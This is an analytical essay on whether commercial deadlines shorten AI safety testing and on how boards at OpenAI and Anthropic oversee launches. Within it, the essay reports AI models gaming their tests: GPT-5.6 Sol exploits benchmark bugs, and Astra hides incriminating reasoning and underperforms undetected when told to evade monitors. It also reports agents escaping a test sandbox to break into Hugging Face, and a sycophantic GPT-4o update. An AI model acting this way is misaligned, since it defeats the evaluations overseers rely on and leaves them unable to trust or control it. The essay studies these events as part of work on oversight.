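OpenAI chose to launch the day before Google's developer conference, which suggests that it wanted to announce first, but a company can plan such a date months ahead without shortening its safety testing. The most specific claim that OpenAI did shorten testing comes from a lawsuit.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They alleged that Altman had moved up the model's launch deadline to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

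The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, that Altman chose 13 May after learning the date of Google's event, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to attack the model. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into a week. OpenAI has denied liability.

Parts of the complaint go beyond the public evidence. It credits press reports for the one-week test, but the Post's article didn't mention months of planned testing or an order from Altman. The complaint also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, so he wasn't describing GPT-4o's final tests as an insider. Other families' lawsuits make the same claim about the compressed schedule,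 according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which publicised them, but the repetition isn't additional evidence.

It is also uncertain whether more time for the Preparedness tests would have helped Adam Raine, because those tests looked for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, not for how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. The complaint makes a more direct connection through the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behavior. It claims that the rush left the rules in conflict, because ChatGPT had to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also assume good intentions and avoid asking users what they meant. If evidence shows that staff noticed the conflict and ran out of time to fix it, the launch date will matter much more to the case.

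### From months to days, April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers. Some evaluators had less than a week to test the upcoming o3 model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

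One tester told the Financial Times that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reports that a former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints it had tested were almost identical to the final models.

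Tests on an earlier checkpoint remain useful if the last weeks of training change only the model's tone, but they may be badly out of date if those weeks teach it to use new tools. A lab can settle the dispute over checkpoints by repeating the most important tests on the final version and publishing both sets of results. OpenAI later wrote in the o3 system card that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but METR's work covered only earlier checkpoints.

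Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the schedule on the record, saying the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

This is a strong anonymous report because several sources with direct experience agreed on the main point. The contrast between six months and a few days is less reliable. When GPT-4 was new in 2023, testers had to invent many of the tests as they went along. By 2025 OpenAI could run a large set of existing tests on any new model, so a shorter schedule didn't mean proportionally less testing. The two figures might also measure different things, such as the length of a whole testing programme and the length of one person's access.

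### An update that testers doubted

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

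OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision in unusual detail. The automated tests had looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, and the experts hadn't used that word. Management weighed the good test results against a vague objection and launched the update, which the company later called "the wrong call".

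Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated results overrule the human testers. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Similar evidence of what users liked then helped persuade OpenAI to release the model.

OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account, so this isn't a clear case of a launch date cutting tests short. A few more days of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. The case is better evidence of how OpenAI assigned the burden of proof. The company treated the update as ready unless someone could show that it was harmful, which a tester with only a vague concern couldn't do. A fixed launch date makes that burden harder to meet, because turning a vague concern into a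 test takes time.

The company promised to let behaviour problems such as deception and sycophancy block a launch, even when it had to rely on testers' judgment. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases. These changes address the error directly, although outsiders can't see how often testers' doubts have since stopped a launch.

### How long outsiders get

External evaluators' reports are the best public evidence on testing time, because labs rarely publish the schedule of their own tests. The table draws on system cards and evaluators' reports from 2025 and 2026. It shows the number of days from first access to release for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the length of METR's work for o3.

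| Model | Outside evaluator | Days | Version tested | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 | Earlier checkpoint | Access came a week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 | Earlier checkpoints | Simple scaffolds, so scores may be too low |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 28 | Pre-release access | Didn't cover alignment or misuse |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | 12 | Two early checkpoints | No formal assessment |
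| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Not the final safeguards | Couldn't verify the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, plus a version without safeguards | Cheating made the main result unreliable |

METR had only a week with GPT-4.5 but four weeks with GPT-5, so its access grew during 2025 and testing time does not shrink with every release. But so few models can't establish a trend, and other evaluators may have had a different experience.

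A late fix to a model's safeguards may not get proper outside testing, as happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had corrected a problem with the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and that its own testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious attack they had verified. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, couldn't properly test that final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. OpenAI may well have been right, but an independent check matters most after a lab has changed its safeguards.

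METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and still couldn't get a clear measurement of its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model exploited bugs in the tests and broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same tools. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

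METR didn't trust any of these numbers. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. More days might have let METR fix some of the tests, but the problem was mainly with the measurement method. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing. It said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

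Anthropic disclosed similar difficulties in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of the model on 24 January. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but it thought it could learn little from the results because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Better experiments would have taken considerable time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic launched the model without one.

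In the same card, Anthropic confirmed that its staff used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested it and to analyse results. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence its own evaluation. It didn't think this had been a serious danger with Opus 4.6, but expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and schedules stayed tight. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, which is among the most direct statements by a lab that time pressure affects how it tests its models. Using a model to fix evaluation software can also free staff for harder work, if someone checks the changes.

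### Reports that arrive after the model

A lab that runs out of time can launch first and publish the safety report later. The table gives four examples from three companies.

| Model | Public release | First system or model card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
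| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Each company had some defence. OpenAI first offered deep research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and published the system card when it opened the tool to more customers. But early users might have wanted to see the card's warning that OpenAI's biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

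Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release and said it had tested the model. The first model card was short, and outside experts complained that it contained too little about dangerous capabilities to be very useful. The "experimental" label also means little to the public when anyone can use the model.

Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, both competitors of xAI, criticized Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities. None of the four gaps proves that a lab skipped a test, but customers used each model for weeks without knowing what the lab had found.

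A system card published on time can still be unfinished. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, 3 September 2026, then revised it several times that month. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff added limitations to the alignment section six days after launch, cautioning that a lack of observed failures didn't prove the model reliable in every setting. On 22 September they corrected health benchmark scores that came from a misconfigured test. Listing the corrections is good practice, but people who decided to use Astra in the first week didn't have them.

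### Can automation make a short test adequate?

Heidecke's defence is plausible for tests that a computer can score. Software can write and grade 1,000 attempts to break a model in hours, which may take people weeks. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as in GPT-5.6 Sol. In the earlier calculation, automation shortens the average time to find a flaw. If it shortens that time enough, a week of automated testing is as good as several months of manual testing.

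Automated testing also reveals rare failures. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, an 18-fold reduction in failures. A few human testers might never have seen one of the remaining failures. But if the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk may be lower, since the products have other safeguards.

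Testing software mostly finds the kinds of problem that people have designed it to find. OpenAI's tests missed both the sycophantic update and its internal model's sandbox escapes, and staff wrote tests for these problems afterwards. OpenAI tries to reduce this weakness by testing models against automated attackers that it didn't use in training. This is a fair check on whether a model has only learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of.

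Extra test runs also add little if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. OpenAI reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected.

OpenAI's best defence is to combine automated testing with a slower release. It gave a limited group access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and opened the model to everyone in July. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes the company as saying it was still testing the safeguards during the preview. OpenAI called this its "most extensive evaluation period yet" and said it had used both human attackers and large-scale automated testing. A preview lets testers learn from real use before millions of people have the model, but it works only if the lab is willing to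 postpone the wider release when the preview goes badly.

Labs can also move tests earlier, so that a launch date has less influence on them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began requiring Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them internally. A failure found at that stage is far less disruptive than one found the week before a public launch.

### What the law requires

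For years, these practices rested on voluntary promises. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their catastrophic-risk assessment and describes the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed.

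New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety practices. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send regulators a report before putting a model on the market and, with some exceptions, to use independent external evaluators. The code calls for "appropriate" access for those evaluators but largely leaves companies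 to decide what that means in practice.

California and New York mainly regulate what a lab discloses. California's SB 53 bars large developers from publishing a model's safety report weeks after launch, as several did in 2024 and 2025. It doesn't require an outside audit or a minimum number of days for testing, so a lab can rush its tests and still comply if it reports them accurately. A legal minimum would be hard to write because a small update needs less testing than a new frontier model. The law could instead require labs to disclose how long evaluators had, which version they tested and what they had no time to test. Outsiders could then judge the schedule without every model having to follow the same one.

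### The Midas Project's allegation

SB 53's requirement to follow a published framework led to an early public dispute. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune).

OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. The document commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI must assign a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards the model needs. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release and Astra gave no tiers.

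OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It said its safety practices were still based on its older Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explained how they matched particular regulations. It had published results under the older framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped agents had just drawn attention to.

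OpenAI's answer is stronger on substance than on procedure. The Astra card contains many tests of whether the model stays within its permissions and whether monitors can catch it when it doesn't, all of which bear on loss of control. These tests are informative, but they don't show which tier OpenAI would assign or whether it used the safeguards for that tier. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, the legal question is whether its framework and SB 53 required it to publish them, which no court has decided.

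If the Midas Project is right about all three releases, and each counts as one violation, the maximum penalty would total $3 million. Delay cost $50 million in the earlier hypothetical example, so a lab that considered only the money would pay the fine and keep its launch date. The damage to its reputation could be worse than the fine, especially for a company that plans to sell shares to the public.

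California's attorney general has since taken a broader approach, suing OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports since the incident. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to change the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a late launch.

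## Disputes between executives and boards over safety approval

A chief executive can overrule a safety team that wants more time, and the board can overrule the chief executive. To stop a dangerous launch, directors must learn of the danger in time, have the legal power to act, and remain in charge after investors, business partners and staff react. OpenAI's history is the best-documented test of these requirements. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

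A board that is weak in any of these respects will seldom stop a launch. Let i be the chance that directors learn of a danger in time, a the chance that they then have the power to stop the launch, and s the chance that their decision survives the reaction. The chance that they succeed is

i × a × s

As an invented example, suppose i (information) is 50 percent, a (authority) is 90 percent and s (staying power) is 40 percent. Multiplied together, these mean the board would stop 18 percent of dangerous launches. Perfect legal authority would raise that only to 20 percent, while doubling s would raise it to 36 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any board whose powers are much stronger than its information or its staying power.

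### What OpenAI's directors knew

Most of the sworn evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, and several witnesses had reasons to dislike Altman or favour Musk. Murati now runs a rival lab. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board when Altman returned. Shivon Zilis, another former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But OpenAI also played parts of Murati's and McCauley's depositions, so both sides found some of their testimony useful.

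Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, testified that she learned of the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

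When Toner made this complaint on a podcast two years earlier, Altman said he disagreed strongly with her recollection. He said that he had discussed release plans with the board, and that ChatGPT was a low-key research preview of technology developers had been able to use for months. Directors don't normally approve every product. But few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become famous, and if executives couldn't tell which launches would matter, the board couldn't safely rely on them to report only the important ones.

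Around the same time, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India access to an early version of GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. This was a committee of OpenAI and Microsoft staff, separate from the board of directors. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about the episode. The TechCrunch article *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

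Microsoft's statements support her on the main point. When another former employee described the test to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version, and said the safety board had approved them only afterwards. Further details come from press reporting rather than testimony. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the lapse by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

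The trial bypassed OpenAI's safety check where commercial pressure was greatest, because the company that ran it without approval was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. The trial was limited and may have harmed nobody.

Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. As a precaution, she had the safety board review the model.

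The New Yorker identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, 11 days before the board dismissed Altman. McCauley named the same model in her deposition and said Altman had misreported the lawyers' view. Business Insider's account of her testimony, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, places the launch in India, which suggests its reporters combined this dispute with the earlier one about Bing.

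Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said she had needed him to lead clearly and not undermine her. Her testimony is therefore good evidence that Altman gave her wrong information about a safety review, but weak evidence that he wanted to release a dangerous model. It is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review, because she says the review took place.

At the trial, Musk's lawyers asked their expert witness David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He estimated that Musk's side had paid him $300,000 to $375,000. His reasoning is sound, since a board that judges a process only by its results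 will learn of a bad process too late. But one of the two things the lawyers asked him to assume conflicts with Murati's sworn account.

| Episode | Alleged failure | Main evidence | Did a review take place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Executives didn't tell directors before the launch | Sworn testimony from Toner and Zilis | No review by the directors, by their account |
| GPT-4 in India, around late 2022 | Microsoft tested the model on users before the Deployment Safety Board saw it | Sworn testimony from Campbell, and Microsoft's confirmation | Yes, afterwards, according to Microsoft |
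| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman misreported the legal department's view | Sworn testimony from Murati and McCauley | Yes, because Murati insisted |

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not."

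These answers concern Altman's honesty in general and don't settle what he told Murati. He may have misunderstood the lawyers, or they may have told him something narrower, such as that no law required a review. Murati used the word "misalignment" for the difference between his account and Kwon's, which leaves some room for a mistake. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said, "Not always" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

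In all three cases, directors depended on executives to tell them what was happening. McCauley testified that the board had developed "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Better reporting would have been of limited help because the safety reviews were immature. Toner compared building models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

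### The dispute over "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023, Toner published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper examines how governments and companies can use "costly signals" to convince others that they mean what they promise about AI. These are actions whose consequences would deter anyone who didn't mean them.

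The paper describes four ways a company can show that it will keep its word. It can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, accept an up-front cost it won't recover, commit itself to a series of future costs, or accept a cost now that it can recover only if it behaves as promised. As an example, the paper praises Anthropic for holding back its Claude chatbot until a rival had released something similar, and contrasts this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off at other companies.

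The New York Times reported that Altman told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

A director of an ordinary company who publicly compared it unfavourably with a competitor could expect a similar complaint. But OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, and it had appointed people like Toner partly for their independent views on AI policy. A director who can't criticise a launch in print may also feel less free to criticise one in a board meeting.

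The argument then turned to candour. According to TechCrunch's account of the trial, Altman lied to another director about McCauley's intention to remove Toner. In March 2024 Altman told reporters that he had believed a director was harming OpenAI, and he apologised for not handling the matter with "more grace and care", but he didn't say that he had lied.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever, who was the company's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman and resigned.

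The four had the authority to do this. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its commercial arm, and investors had no seats on the board. McCauley testified that she had joined in 2018 believing the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

The board's decision lasted less than a week. OpenAI's staff had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. The directors had made Murati interim chief executive, but she supported Altman's return, and on Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new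 research group.

By then staff were signing a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed it. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI who wanted one.

Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. An employee who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares, and can't count on colleagues to do the same. The offer removed much of that risk, and the letter showed each signer that the others were ready to leave too. If they had gone, OpenAI would have lost the people who knew how to build its models, while Microsoft would have gained them and kept its existing rights to much of the technology. The directors might have kept control of OpenAI but would have had no say over the work once it moved to Microsoft.

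The staff letter is strong evidence that employees feared for OpenAI's future, but much weaker evidence of what they thought about the board's complaints against Altman. Campbell, who thought OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety, testified that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and had written a memo to the board accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati also feared a collapse and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation.

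Altman returned under an agreement reached late on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as new directors. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

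The directors were partly responsible for their own defeat. They gave the public no example of the conduct they objected to, and Murati said they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". They might have lasted longer if they had prepared their evidence, warned Microsoft and explained themselves to employees.

Dismissing a popular chief executive is also much more drastic than delaying a product. Few employees would resign over another month of testing, so a board that couldn't remove Altman might still have been able to postpone a launch. But directors who had watched the events of November would know that they could lose their seats in a serious quarrel with the chief executive.

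### Was the dismissal about safety?

The evidence doesn't support the idea that the directors dismissed Altman to stop him from racing ahead with something dangerous. Shear, who had taken the job after asking the directors for their reasons, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Many people came to believe otherwise after some reports, within days of the dismissal, linked it to a research advance called Q* that had supposedly alarmed staff.

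OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the former directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners.

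WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It said they had moved too quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

The finding carries weight because the investigators had access to documents and to people on both sides. But Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the agreement that restored Altman, and OpenAI published only a summary. Zilis testified that one of her greatest concerns about the affair was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

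The former directors' testimony mostly agrees with WilmerHale's findings. Toner said the decision had "no single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. None of this describes a dispute over whether a particular model was safe to release.

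Trust was still closely connected to safety. Two of the witnesses' examples of Altman's lack of candour concerned safety reviews, and a board can't judge whether a launch is safe if it can't believe what its chief executive tells it. The most accurate reading is that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he was preventing them from overseeing the company, including its approach to safety.

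Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for government regulation. Taylor and Summers replied that they had been in almost daily contact with the company for six months and had found Altman highly forthcoming. Both pairs were describing their own experience, and Altman may well have behaved differently towards a board that had just reinstated him. Murati testified that after his return he was still slow to make decisions and still told people what they wanted to hear.

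### What the verdict decided

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a public judgment on this history. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and asked the court to remove both men from their positions. Altman replied that creating a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

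On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year deadline, Fortune (2026) reports. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not rule on whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, or on OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

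The verdict also doesn't establish whether Altman misled anyone about a safety review, though some people say it cleared him and others say the trial proved he lied. Musk's lawyers used the Deployment Safety Board episodes mainly to attack Altman's credibility and show that he had strayed from the mission. Even if the jury had reached the merits, it could have ruled for either side without deciding what he told Murati.

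### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

No board-level body at a frontier lab is publicly known to have stopped a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to do so. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until its safety concerns were resolved. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

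The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to let it turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. In return it made a series of commitments:

- The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
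- It can require safeguards and can halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Kolter can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

On paper, this corrects several weaknesses from 2023. The chair no longer has to rely entirely on what the chief executive chooses to report, and the committee can delay a model without dismissing anyone. Regulators in two states would also have reason to intervene if OpenAI ignored the committee.

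In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence about what it has done. It might have required several delays that OpenAI announced as ordinary schedule changes, or it might have approved everything.

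In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and quotes an explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It doesn't mention the committee, though this would have been a natural occasion to credit it. The directors may have played a part in private, but the public evidence suggests that executives and staff made the decision.

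Halting a release also comes too late to prevent some of the dangers that have since appeared. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test, before OpenAI had released the more capable of the models involved. To prevent such an accident, directors would have to know about risky training and internal use as they happened.

It is also unclear how well the committee would withstand a revolt. Employees, investors and the foundation all still stand to lose money from a long delay. One of OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the nonprofit had gained from the commercial business, citing its stake in the company, worth an estimated $200 billion. That stake gives the foundation a great deal to spend on its mission, but if halting a launch cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the foundation would lose $10 billion on paper.

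### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, four out of seven according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its public offering, the Trust can generally remove those directors too, and its trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested".

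Four votes would be enough to delay a model or replace the chief executive. But the Trust can't instruct the directors it elects on a particular launch. If those directors approved a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees' main remedy would be to replace them, which is a slow way to stop an imminent release. The trustees also tend to find out late, because under Anthropic's safety policy they normally receive release decisions only after management has made them.

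Public shareholders can't easily punish the Trust for caution, so its directors have better protection from investors than those of most listed companies. The founders' voting majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors.

The founders and employees are a greater threat to the Trust's independence because, by thezvi's reading of the filing, they can overrule it if they act together. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over only after that. He also thinks the Trust looks like a sound body for governing a company, but not one designed for AI safety.

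In 2023, OpenAI staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board. Anthropic's employees have a formal alternative, because their charitable pledges come with special votes. These votes could protect safety if the trustees became careless and the staff objected, but they could also help the founders override trustees who were right to be cautious.

The share offering has recreated one of the pressures of 2023. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year. Until about May 2027, many employees will own shares whose price could fall sharply if the board stopped a major launch, and they would see the loss in the daily share price.

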